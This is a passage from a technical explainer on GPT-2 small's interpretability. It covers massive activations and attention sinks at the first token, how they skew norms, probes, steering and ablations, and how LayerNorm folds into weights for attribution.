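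Sun and colleagues also found that the massive values disappear in GPT-2's last layer. Since blocks can only add to the residual stream, something must write a large negative number to the same coordinate. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a more general pattern in which one or a few early blocks create the massive values and one or a few late blocks add nearly the opposite. Position 0 is convenient for this cancellation because it can attend only to itself. Its residual stream therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, so a late block can learn a fixed vector to subtract.

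### How ordinary tokens grow over the layers

At ordinary tokens, by contrast, the standard deviation of GPT-2 small's residual-stream coordinates averages about 2 after layer 0 and almost 16 after layer 11. For a vector with mean zero, the norm is the standard deviation times $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, so these values correspond to norms of about 55 and 440. The norm therefore rises eightfold, or about 21% per layer on average, and grows faster towards the end.

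People also cite a growth rate of 4.5% per layer for GPT-2, but that figure is for GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models. The rate holds there from about layer 5 to layer 41, for a fivefold increase overall. It greatly understates the growth in GPT-2 small.

LayerNorm is a likely reason for the growth. Each block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, which makes it hard to compute how large a vector would erase something already there. Writing new information at a larger scale is easier, because the old information is then relatively smaller after the next normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights that write to the residual stream grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs, so at least part of the growth is built into the weights. The explanation is still tentative, and some EleutherAI models have norms that fall in later layers.

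Growing norms are common in other models too. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports increases of 3.1 times in GPT-J, 3.7 times in Pythia and 8.8 times in a Llama model over five measured layers.

Position 0 looks more extreme when you compare coordinates than when you compare norms, because an ordinary vector's norm combines 768 moderate values. If an ordinary vector has a norm of 100, its typical coordinate is about 3.6. A coordinate of 3,000 at position 0 is over 800 times that, but the ratio of the two norms is only 30. For GPT-2 Medium, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a norm ratio close to ten, and that the norms even out after LayerNorm is removed. The ratio also changes with depth, because position 0's norm jumps in the early layers and falls in the late ones while the other tokens' norms keep growing.

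### LayerNorm applied to the large value

Take a vector of 768 numbers with one coordinate at 3,000 and the rest at 0. Its mean is $3000/768 \approx 3.9$, and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{3000^2}{768} - 3.9^2} \approx 108$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by 108. Before the learned scale and bias are applied, the large coordinate becomes $(3000 - 3.9)/108 \approx 27.7$ and each of the others becomes about −0.04.

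Normalising any vector with a single nonzero coordinate gives that coordinate a size of $\sqrt{767}$, or about 27.7, so a value of 1,000 would produce the same normalised vector as 3,000. This may be why the original value can drift. In one run that continued training from the published GPT-2 weights, it fell from about 3,000 to 1,000.

LayerNorm makes all the other coordinates at position 0 very small. If the particular word there gives one of them a value of 5, dividing by 108 leaves about 0.05. At an ordinary token with norm 100, LayerNorm divides by about 3.6, and the same 5 becomes about 1.4. Later blocks therefore receive information about the first word at roughly a thirtieth of the usual strength. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect in larger models, where tokens with massive activations became almost identical after normalisation. They note that the few massive values almost entirely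 determine the divisor at such tokens.

### What one position does to the statistics

Now take a prompt of 40 tokens, with a norm of 3,000 at position 0 and an illustrative norm of 100 at each of the other 39. The first token's share of the total squared norm is

$$\frac{3000^2}{3000^2 + 39 \times 100^2} = \frac{9{,}000{,}000}{9{,}390{,}000} \approx 96\%$$

The problem is worse with shorter prompts. The share is 98.5% for the 14-token IOI sentence with an end-of-text token in front, and still 47% for a full context of 1,024 tokens.

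The table shows the effect on some simple averages in the 40-token prompt. It assumes that coordinate 447 averages zero at ordinary tokens.

| Statistic | All 40 positions | Without position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean norm | 172.5 | 100 |
| Root-mean-square norm | 485 | 100 |
| Coordinate 447 of the mean vector | 75 | 0 |

If an analyst mean-ablates the residual stream using an average over all positions, the value inserted in coordinate 447 might be 75, which is much too large for an ordinary token and much too small for position 0. Averaging separately at each position avoids the problem.

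**Principal components.** In the same example, if the ordinary vectors average to zero, about 96% of the variance lies along the line between position 0 and the rest. The first principal component then points almost exactly along coordinate 447, and a plot of the first two components shows one distant point and a tight cluster. For this reason, Ning and colleagues often leave out position 0 before reducing dimensions. In other plots they scale every vector to unit length, which keeps the first token but discards all information about norms.

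A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a token is a name, from an activation vector. Analysts often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation first. Including position 0 raises the standard deviation of coordinate 447 to about 470, so an ordinary difference of 5 in that coordinate shrinks to 0.01 and the probe can barely use it. Also, if most positive examples are the first token in their prompts, the probe can separate the classes using coordinate 447 alone, so high accuracy doesn't show that it detects the property.

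Analysts steer a model by adding a chosen vector to the residual stream, often with a length set as a fraction of the typical norm. In the example, a tenth of an ordinary token's norm is 10, but a tenth of the mean norm over all positions is 17, and a tenth of the root mean square is 48, nearly five times the intended strength. Because the typical norm grows over layers, a steering vector of length 20 is over a third of it after layer 0 but under 5% after layer 11, so comparing layers at a fixed length favours the early ones. At position 0 in the middle layers, the same vector has almost no effect because LayerNorm divides it by about 108.

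Squared error gives position 0 far more weight than other tokens. A 1% error at position 0, where the norm is about 3,000, contributes $30^2 = 900$. An ordinary token contributes that much only when its error is 30% of its norm. In a 40-token input, a model that reproduced position 0 perfectly and output zeros for the other 39 tokens would still account for 96% of the total squared norm. This is especially a problem when training sparse autoencoders.

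These distortions are strongest between layer 2 and the last layer. An analyst who plots a statistic by layer without excluding position 0 may see an abrupt change early on and another near the end, and mistake them for stages in how the model processes text. Plotting the median norm next to the mean is a quick way to check for this, because the median hardly changes when one token in forty is extreme.

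### Leaving position 0 out of the statistics but in the model

Excluding position 0 means dropping its vectors from an average, a training set or a loss after the model has run, not deleting its activations during the forward pass. Sun and colleagues tested deletion during the forward pass on LLaMA2-7B. Setting the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear made the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, too large to compute. Setting them to their average values left perplexity on WikiText unchanged at 5.47. Sun and colleagues didn't run this test on GPT-2, but its massive value has a similar role in attracting attention, so zeroing the residual stream at position 0 is a risky baseline there too.

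When the data contain several documents in one sequence, or prompts padded to equal length, the mask should cover every end-of-text token as well as position 0. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reports a much larger standard deviation in GPT-2 small both at the first position and at end-of-text tokens. In GPT-2 XL, padding positions, which analysts often fill with end-of-text tokens, also have very high norms. These results may be consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that only the starting token has massive activations, because ordinary text may contain no later end-of-text tokens.

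Masking position 0 removes the first token of the text from the analysis unless the prompt begins with an end-of-text token.

### Whether to prepend the end-of-text token

Analysts often read GPT-2's activations with TransformerLens, a Python library. By default, it adds a beginning-of-sequence token, which for GPT-2 is the end-of-text token, to the front of any text. It does this even for models trained without such a token because, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), "attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state". Hugging Face's fast tokenizer for GPT-2 adds no such token, even with the option for special tokens switched on. The same sentence can therefore start at position 1 in TransformerLens and at position 0 with the Hugging Face tokenizer.

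It is unclear which choice is closer to GPT-2's training. Radford and colleagues describe the training text but not how each 1,024-token sequence began. A common method is to join documents with end-of-text tokens between them and cut the result into equal blocks, so most blocks start mid-document with an arbitrary token at position 0. The experiments on the first token fit this account. If the end-of-text token had always come first, the split between its embedding and the first position vector would be arbitrary, as with BERT's special tokens. There would then be no particular reason for the sink to survive when Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the token's contribution. This evidence is indirect and doesn't settle the question.

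*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that more recent open models follow no consistent practice on using a beginning token. It also reports a comparison on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. After the longer of two training runs, the model trained with a beginning token scored 59.13% and the one trained without it scored 59.03%. A dedicated token also doesn't prevent the massive values. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learnable token in front of every sequence, and it still developed them.

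The main advantage of prepending an end-of-text token is that the massive value falls on a token whose content doesn't matter. Without it, "Mary" is at position 0 in the prompt "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The residual stream there is mostly coordinate 447 from layer 2 onward, and heads that attend to position 0 may do so because it is an attention sink rather than because of the name. An analyst comparing this prompt with "John and Mary went…" could mistake the effect of position 0 for a difference between the two names.

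Running the model on a single token is the obvious way to get a word's activation without context, but it works poorly because it puts the word at position 0. In a comparison with the activations of the same tokens in 50 long texts, the word alone matched less well than an end-of-text token followed by the word, and even less well than an end-of-text token followed by an unrelated word. Putting a random token before the word instead of the end-of-text token also gave a better match than running the word alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from moving the word out of position 0, and less from the choice of token in front of it.

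Prepending the end-of-text token moves every word to the next position vector. It may also signal the start of a new document, which can change the model's predictions. Results can also be harder to compare with published work that used bare prompts. Running the prompt with and without the token is worthwhile, but the two runs differ in both the token at position 0 and the position of every word. A third run with a line break in place of the end-of-text token helps separate these effects, because it keeps every word in the same position as in the prepended run.

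For most new analyses of GPT-2 small, it is safer to prepend `<|endoftext|>`, keep it in the forward pass and exclude it from the statistics. But an analyst building on an existing circuit or feature dictionary should first reproduce the original convention and then test the other one. Omitting the token matters less when the prompt's first word is irrelevant to the task, like "When" in the standard IOI sentence.

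### Errors in indexing, and how to find them

The second " John" is at position 9 in the bare IOI prompt, but adding an end-of-text token in front moves it to position 10 and the comma to position 9. An analyst who counts positions with Hugging Face's tokenizer and then patches position 9 in TransformerLens will patch the comma. If the effect is small, the analyst may conclude that the repeated name hardly matters. In a plot of patching effects by position, the same mistake puts the peak for " John" under the label " gave".

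Results at the last token can look correct despite this error, because programmers usually select that token with the index −1, which stays the same when a token is added to the front of the prompt.

The same mismatch can arise within TransformerLens. It adds the end-of-text token only when the input is a string, so a script that passes a list of token numbers gets no extra token unless the list already contains one. The documentation also recommends switching the option off when tokenizing a fragment of a longer prompt, and identifies leaving it on as the usual source of off-by-one errors. For example, a script that looks up the answer token " Mary" with the default setting gets two tokens, end-of-text followed by " Mary". If the script takes the first token for both " Mary" and " John", it compares the end-of-text logit with itself, and the logit difference is exactly zero on every prompt.

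The missing space before the first word causes a related error. An opening "Mary" and a later " Mary" are different tokens, even with an end-of-text token prepended, so a comparison between them mixes a difference in embedding with a difference in position. Adding a space before the first word gives it the same token as later occurrences, though a document would rarely begin that way.

With padding, a token's column in the stored array can differ from its position in the model. When a batch contains prompts of different lengths, the software may pad the shorter ones on the left, so a prompt's first token might sit in column 5. TransformerLens then prevents attention to the padding and adjusts the position vectors so that this token receives the vector for position 0. Masking column 0 would remove a padding token but leave the massive value in the data. The analyst has to mask both the padding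 and the first token after it.

A few checks catch most of these mistakes:

- Print every token next to its index, and have the script stop if the token at the chosen index is not the expected one.
- Plot the norm at each position after layer 2. A prompt should have one extreme value, at the token the analyst regards as first. A second one suggests a duplicated end-of-text token or unmasked padding.
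- Compare position 0 between prompts. If both start with the end-of-text token, their activations there must agree at every layer, apart from rounding, because position 0 cannot attend to later tokens. Patching it from one prompt to the other must have no effect.

Measured norms can also differ between software versions. TransformerLens's older interface subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, which gives every residual stream vector a mean of zero without changing the model's output. The interface recommended from version 3.0 keeps Hugging Face's original weights by default. For a vector with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared norm is $768(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$, and centring removes the second term. In the worked example, this reduces the norm only from 3,000 to about 2,998. The change can be proportionally larger at ordinary tokens, so an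 analyst comparing norms with published figures should check which weights produced them.

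## Reading attention patterns dominated by the first token

An attention map of GPT-2 small usually has one bright column at position 0 and much fainter marks elsewhere. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured this on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and found that the first token received 57% of the attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. They called this pattern "null attention" and left it out of their analysis as uninformative. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar figure, 52%, for GPT-2 Medium.

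Whether an analyst can ignore the first-token column depends on what a head writes to the residual stream when it attends to that token. Knowing how the model produces the column also helps, because the same mechanism controls how strongly many heads act.

### A score that is the same for every query

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the column to one part of the attention score. Substituting the formulas for the query and the key gives four terms:

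$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q u_i)\cdot(W_K u_j) + (W_Q u_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K u_j) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels them. The first depends on both tokens. The third depends only on the token that receives the attention:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q\cdot(W_K u_j) = \sum_d c_d\, u_{j,d}, \qquad c = W_K^\top b_Q$$

This term raises or lowers the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every query. In layer 0, as the weight analysis of position showed, it tends to favour rare and recent tokens. From layer 3 on, it strongly favours position 0, and Ran-Milo and colleagues measured values of $\Delta_0$ that are clearly separated from those at all other positions.

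The softmax shows how large an advantage the first token needs. Take the last token of a 40-token input, and suppose the 39 positions other than position 0 all have the same score. If position 0 has a raw score higher by $a$, its attention weight is

$$A_{i0} = \frac{e^{a/8}}{e^{a/8} + 39}$$

Each head divides its scores by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. With $a = 0$, the first token's weight is 2.5%. A weight of 56% requires $e^{a/8} \approx 50$, so $a/8 \approx 3.9$ and $a \approx 31$. With 1,023 other tokens with equal scores, the same advantage would give a weight of under 5%, so a strong sink in a full context needs a larger advantage or lower scores on other tokens.

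An advantage of 31 is easy to reach at position 0. When one coordinate dominates a vector, LayerNorm sets that coordinate to about 27.7 before applying its learned scale and bias, so a coefficient $c_d$ of about 1.1 on it would be enough.

### From the first position vector to the first key

The large coordinates come from the position vector $p_0 = W_P[0]$. Ran-Milo and colleagues define the effective positional encoding of position $i$ as the position vector plus its image under the first MLP:

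$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}_0(p_i)$$

This is an approximation because the MLP is nonlinear and, in the real model, receives the token and position together. To check it, they ran token embeddings through the MLP with and without the position vector and compared the difference with $\mathrm{EPE}_i$. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 0.

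In layers 3 to 10, the coefficients $c_d$ tend to be much larger at coordinates 138, 378 and 447, which dominate $\mathrm{EPE}_0$, than at the rest. In most heads, $W_K$ therefore maps the position signal $\mathrm{EPE}_0$ to a vector that points in a similar direction to the query bias $b_Q$. For every other position, the corresponding similarity is mostly negative.

The model adds $p_0$ to the first token's embedding, and the first MLP turns it into a few very large coordinates. In later layers, the key weights map those coordinates to a key aligned with the query bias. All queries include that bias, so they score position 0 highly unless their content-dependent part counteracts it.

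### Ten runs of the same inputs

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit on 300 inputs, 100 each of film reviews, school mathematics problems and Python code, all cut to 40 tokens. They averaged the attention to position 0 from queries in the second half of each input, over all heads in layers 3 to 10. Including earlier queries would have inflated the average because they have few tokens to attend to. The excluded layers have weaker sinks.

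| Change to the model | Attention to position 0 | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Query biases set to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Position 0 given the vector of position 1 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Effective encodings of positions 0 and 1 swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same place | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
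| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 | 100.0% |

Heads that spread their attention evenly would put about 0.034 of it on the first token for these queries. Replacing the first position vector reduces attention to the first token below that level.

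The two swaps act on the output of the first MLP. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be its outputs at positions 0 and 1, and $\hat u_0$ and $\hat u_1$ the two encodings scaled to unit length. With $\alpha = m_0\cdot\hat u_0$, the swap is

$$m_0 \leftarrow m_0 - \alpha\hat u_0 + \alpha\hat u_1, \qquad m_1 \leftarrow m_1 + \alpha\hat u_0 - \alpha\hat u_1$$

Swapping the effective encodings reduces attention to position 0 to roughly the level it would have if attention were spread evenly. Ran-Milo and colleagues say that transplanting the signal moves the sink to the new position, and that swapping with positions other than 1 works similarly. Swapping the raw vectors has almost no effect, so they conclude that later layers use the version processed by the MLP. This control may be weak, because if the MLP's output contains little of the raw vector $p_0$, then $\alpha$ is small and the swap barely changes anything.

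With every position vector removed, attention to the first token is still 0.099, nearly three times what it would be if attention were spread evenly. The causal mask may account for some of this, since position 0 is still the only position that can attend to only one token. The run without MLPs is harder to interpret because it removes most of the model's other processing along with the first MLP's contribution to the sink.

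### The later MLP and the remaining sink

Ran-Milo and colleagues place the origin of the pattern in layer 0, but coordinate 447 gets most of its value of 3,000 from the MLP in layer 2. These findings are compatible if the layer 0 MLP creates the pattern and the layer 2 MLP amplifies it. Each MLP uses the same weights at every position, so the layer 2 MLP needs a signal in its input that marks position 0, and the layer 0 MLP provides one. Ran-Milo and colleagues also observed later MLPs processing the position signal in a similar way, though more weakly.

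Their swap supports this order, because changing the output of the first MLP was enough to remove the sink from layers after the amplification. But they skipped all the MLPs together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the layer 2 MLP contributes to the sink. Skipping only that MLP would test this. The effect could be smaller than the growth to 3,000 suggests, because once a coordinate dominates the vector, increasing it further barely changes its value after LayerNorm.

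The circuit also doesn't fully explain the sink. With the query biases removed, attention to position 0 still averages 0.251 over many heads. In the softmax example, that weight corresponds to a raw advantage of about 21, down from 31. Converting an average this way is rough, but the result suggests that the bias term supplies less than half of the advantage. Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the rest to secondary contributors they have not identified.

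One candidate is the term that depends on both tokens. From layer 4 on, nearly all queries in GPT-2 small have a positive dot product with the key weights for coordinate 447. If ordinary residual-stream vectors share a common direction, $W_Q$ can map it to a constant part of the query, which acts like a second query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for models that have no query bias.

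Low scores at the other positions could also contribute. When the key weights for the three large coordinates are zero, little remains of $W_K u_0$, so the first key is close to the bias $b_K$. Position 0 would still receive the most attention if the content of the other keys gave them negative scores. The negative alignment between $b_Q$ and the other position signals suggests that it does. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet. A run that removes both the query bias and the three sets of key weights would at least show whether the attention to position 0 that remains after one removal overlaps with what remains after the other.

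### What a head writes when it attends to position 0

To separate a head's attention weights from the vectors they multiply, write $w_j = W_O W_V u_j$ for what a head would add if it attended only to position $j$, leaving out the value bias. The head's output is then

$$a_i = W_O b_V + A_{i0}\,w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{ij}\,w_j$$

In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the key and value at position 0 are much shorter than at other positions. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) reports that in a retrained GPT-2 Medium, the median head's $w_0$ was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A very large residual stream can still produce a short value because LayerNorm fixes its scale and $W_V$ can map its direction to a vector near zero. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) describes this arrangement in more recent models.

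If $w_0$ is close to zero, the output simplifies to

$$a_i \approx W_O b_V + (1 - A_{i0}) \sum_{j=1}^{i} A'_{ij}\,w_j, \qquad A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i0}}$$

The weights $A'_{ij}$ sum to 1 and show how the head divides its attention among the other tokens. The factor $1 - A_{i0}$ sets how strongly the head writes the result. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats this factor as a gate that needs no extra parameters. A rise in first-token attention from 90% to 99% is hard to see on a colour scale, but it cuts the part of the output that depends on the other tokens to a tenth of its size.

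Many analysts drop position 0 and renormalise the remaining weights, which shows $A'_{ij}$ but hides the gate, $1 - A_{i0}$. A head with 98% of its weight on the first token and 1.5% on " Mary" would then appear to give " Mary" 75% of its attention. It makes sense to show the gate next to the renormalised map. When Vig and Belinkov measured how widely heads spread their attention, they renormalised but excluded any token that gave the first position more than 90% of its attention.

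Dropping the column without renormalising causes a different problem. Vig and Belinkov also calculated how much of a head's remaining attention came from each part of speech. For seven of the 16 parts of speech, they found a head with more than double the average share. But the remaining attention from a token adds up to $1 - A_{i0}$, so this statistic mainly shows which words a head attends from when it attends beyond the first token, and can't show what it attends to.

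### Value-weighted attention

A better plot combines the weight with the size of the vector. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted, transformed value, which in this notation is $A_{ij}\lVert w_j\rVert$. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the end-of-text token and 8% on " Mary", and suppose $\lVert w_j\rVert$ is 1 for the first and 19.4 for the second:

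| Token | Attention weight | Length of $w_j$ | Value-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| end-of-text | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| " Mary" | 0.08 | 19.4 | 1.55 |

An analyst reading the ordinary map would dismiss this head, even though " Mary" contributes more to its output than the first token does. At this ratio of vector lengths, the first token would need about 95% of the attention weight to match the combined contribution of the other tokens if their vectors all pointed the same way, and less if they partly cancelled.

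Value-weighted attention ignores direction, so two long vectors score highly even if they cancel, and a long vector may have no effect on the prediction being studied. An analyst studying one logit difference can instead project $w_j$ onto the relevant direction, which requires accounting for the final LayerNorm.

GPT-2's value vectors include a bias, $b_V$, which some software moves into the layer's output bias. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged but can greatly change the length of the value vector at position 0. It is safer to leave $b_V$ out, as in the definition of $w_j$, because a plot that includes it can attribute to position 0 a large contribution that would be present wherever the head attended.

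### The first token as a way to do nothing

The attention sink may let a head with nothing useful to add do almost nothing, by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is near zero. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) calls this an approximate no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing. Its example is a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. The value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the beginning-of-sequence token, so the head writes a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

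Barbero and colleagues argue that models need to attend heavily to the first token because attention mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing over many layers makes their vectors too similar. They derive an upper bound on how much a change to one token can affect another. The bound sums the products of attention weights along all paths between the two tokens, so putting more weight on the first token lowers it. The derivation does not account for how the change would also alter the attention weights.

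They also changed single words in prompts to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the effect of the change spread further when the beginning token was missing. This is not clean evidence about mixing, because removing the token can damage a model in many other ways. In small models they had trained with the beginning token always present, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. They ran a better-controlled comparison by training models of about 120 million parameters on different context lengths. The models trained on contexts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer contexts developed more, though losses were similar throughout.

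In GPT-2 small, the value vectors at position 0 are short, which fits the no-op account. Ran-Milo and colleagues make no claim about the sink's purpose, and they measured how their interventions affected attention to position 0, not predictions.

Some evidence from other models shows that a short value vector can still matter. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the sink's value vectors tend to point away from those of content tokens. In heads with small outputs, where a short vector can be a large part of the total, setting the sink's value vectors to zero moved the direction of the output towards those typical of content tokens.

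The first token can also supply a constant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the sink as a bias that attention adds to every token's output. It cites as support an experiment in which a GPT-2 trained with explicit extra keys and values to supply this bias developed neither massive activations nor a sink. The bias and no-op interpretations differ mainly in the size of $w_0$. When $w_0$ is not negligible, the added vector $A_{i0}w_0$ always has the same direction, but its length depends on the query. Later components could therefore use its length to detect how far the head was switched off.

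Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a condition for a true no-op. If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight on the sink, its output has length at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, then the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 10$, the limit is about 0.63. A head whose sink value is longer than this must be writing something. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in image models. Some had values less than a fifth of the usual length, while others had values of ordinary length and gave many tokens nearly the same update. They call the second kind broadcast, because a sink in those models can collect information from the whole image and distribute it.

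Position 0 of GPT-2 small attends only to itself, so it cannot receive information from other positions. When every prompt starts with the end-of-text token, $w_0$ is always the same and carries no information about the text.

### Neurons that switch heads off

The query bias makes attention to the first token the default, and the rest of the query can strengthen or weaken that attention. In the softmax example, raising the advantage from 31 to about 53 increases the first token's weight from 56% to 95%, while lowering the advantage to about 12 reduces the weight to 10%. Any component that writes to the residual stream at the query's position can cause such a change.

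Gurnee and colleagues looked for single MLP neurons that do this. A neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. They scored each pair of a neuron and a later head by

$$h = (W_Q\, w_{\text{out}})\cdot k_0$$

with $w_{\text{out}}$ scaled to unit length. A positive score means that activating the neuron should increase the head's attention to the first token. The score is a shortcut for finding candidates, since it ignores the LayerNorm before the head and how strongly the neuron activates on real text.

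They then tested candidate neurons by deleting a neuron's contribution only from one head's input at the current token. In the retrained GPT-2 Medium, deleting positive activations of neuron 3594 in layer 4 reduced head 5.0's attention to the first token and increased the norm of the head's output. They show five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off. The neuron numbers don't apply to GPT-2 small, but the score takes little compute there because it needs only the weights and the first token's key.

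These neurons complicate circuit analysis. If ablating a neuron makes a later name mover write " Mary" more strongly, the neuron may carry no information about names and may only have kept the head's attention on position 0. To check, the analyst can compare $A'_{ij}$ and the gate $1 - A_{i0}$ before and after the ablation. If only the gate changes, the neuron controls how strongly the head acts but not which tokens it selects.

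### Telling an idle head from one that uses the first token

Attention to position 0 is a poor test of whether a head matters. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) compares 12 ways of finding idle heads in 14 newer models by switching off the heads each method selects and measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Selecting heads by their first-token weight allowed 4.61% of them to be switched off on average while keeping accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. The best of the other measures allowed 12.18%. In eight of the models, the best measure was the length of a head's output relative to the average in its layer. None of the 14 was a GPT-2, but first-token weight can mislead in any transformer, because a head can produce a small output by attending to several tokens with short value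 vectors, and a head that attends mostly to the first token can still write something important with its remaining weight.

Interventions on one head can distinguish these cases. The table lists the results expected from the formula for $a_i$ when the prompt starts with the end-of-text token.

| Intervention | Idle head | Head that adds a constant through position 0 | Head that uses its remaining weight |
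|---|---|---|---|
| Set $w_0$ to zero and keep the attention weights | little change | changes the prediction | little change |
| Replace the head's output with its mean at that position | little change | little change if $A_{i0}$ is steady | changes the prediction |
| Block attention to position 0 and renormalise | may change the prediction | may change the prediction | may change the prediction |

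Blocking attention is the least informative of these tests, though it is the most tempting. If a head had 90% of its weight on position 0, blocking that position multiplies its other weights by ten, so a head that was writing almost nothing now writes at full strength. A large effect then shows that the head relied on having a sink for its attention. Fesser and colleagues saw this in image models. Setting the sink's value to zero in no-op heads did little damage, but giving the sink an ordinary value or removing attention to it disrupted the model's later representations.

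If zeroing the whole head has a large effect and mean ablation has almost none, later components probably rely on the head's constant output, which includes $W_O b_V$ and the average contribution of the first token.

A head can also be idle on one kind of text and active on another. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo and colleagues examined a head in Llama 2 7B that mostly attended to the first token on Wikipedia text but was active on code from GitHub. Zeroing its output clearly worsened predictions on the code. A null result on IOI sentences is therefore evidence only that the head is idle on those sentences. Before calling the head idle in general, an analyst should search varied text for the tokens where $1 - A_{i0}$ is largest and repeat the ablation there.

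## Attributing outputs to components through LayerNorm

An analyst who finds a head that is active on the prompts of interest usually wants to know how much it raises the logit of the correct answer. The simplest measure, the dot product of the head's output with the unembedding of the correct token (e.g. " Mary"), ignores the final LayerNorm. The difficulty comes from LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation, since its other operations are linear.

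### The parts that fold into the weights

A linear map follows every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small, such as a head's query map, the first layer of an MLP or the unembedding. If that map has weights $W$ and bias $\beta$, its output is

$$W\Big(g\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)}+b\Big)+\beta \;=\; \frac{W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,\big(x-\mu(x)\mathbf{1}\big)}{\sigma(x)}+\big(\beta+Wb\big)$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ is a matrix with the entries of $g$ on its diagonal and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. On the right-hand side, the learned scale $g$ multiplies the columns of $W$, and the learned bias $b$ is part of the map's own bias. Software can compute both products once and then drop $g$ and $b$ from the model.

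Subtracting the mean is linear too, because the mean is itself a weighted sum of the coordinates. The matrix $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/768$ does the subtraction, and multiplying $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ by $P$ subtracts from each row of that matrix the row's own mean. The whole step becomes

$$\text{output} = \frac{W'x}{\sigma(x)}+\beta', \qquad W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,P, \qquad \beta' = \beta + Wb$$

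*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes this folding as standard preprocessing. A two-coordinate example shows that it leaves the output unchanged. Take $x = (5, 1)$, a learned scale $g = (2, 1)$, no biases, and a single row of weights $(1, 3)$. The mean of $x$ is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so LayerNorm normalizes $x$ to $(1, -1)$ and then scales it to $(2, -1)$. The dot product with $(1, 3)$ is −1. Folding instead multiplies the row by $g$ to get $(2, 3)$, then subtracts the row's mean of 2.5 to get $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The dot product of this row with the original $x$ is −2, and dividing by the standard deviation of 2 gives −1 again.

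GPT-2 small uses the same table $W_E$ for the embedding and the unembedding. Folding the final LayerNorm's scale $g$ into the unembedding makes the two tables differ, so the software has to store them separately. Projecting a head's output onto the raw row of $W_E$ for " Mary" omits $g$. Since $g$ stretches the coordinates by different amounts, this mistake can change which components appear to favour the name, as well as the size of their contributions. The folded bias gives each vocabulary entry a constant logit that belongs to no component, so a breakdown that omits it won't add up to the model's logit.

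Analysts often also centre the unembedding, which subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from every logit. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so a component that raises all 50,257 of them by 2 has no effect on the probabilities. Without centring, that component would appear to support the right answer. Taking the logit difference between two tokens also removes such constants, with no need for centring.

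LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation can't be folded into $W$. Doubling the input to a fixed matrix doubles its output, but dividing $x$ and $2x$ by their standard deviations gives nearly the same vector. The divisor also differs between positions and prompts, so no single constant could replace it in the original model.

### Frozen attribution and direct effect

Let $r$ be the final residual stream at one position and $c$ the output of one component there. Let $d$ be the readout, which is the folded unembedding row of the token of interest, or the difference between two such rows for a logit difference. Leaving out the constant from the bias, the score is $L = d\cdot r/\sigma(r)$. The component's share of it can mean either of two things:

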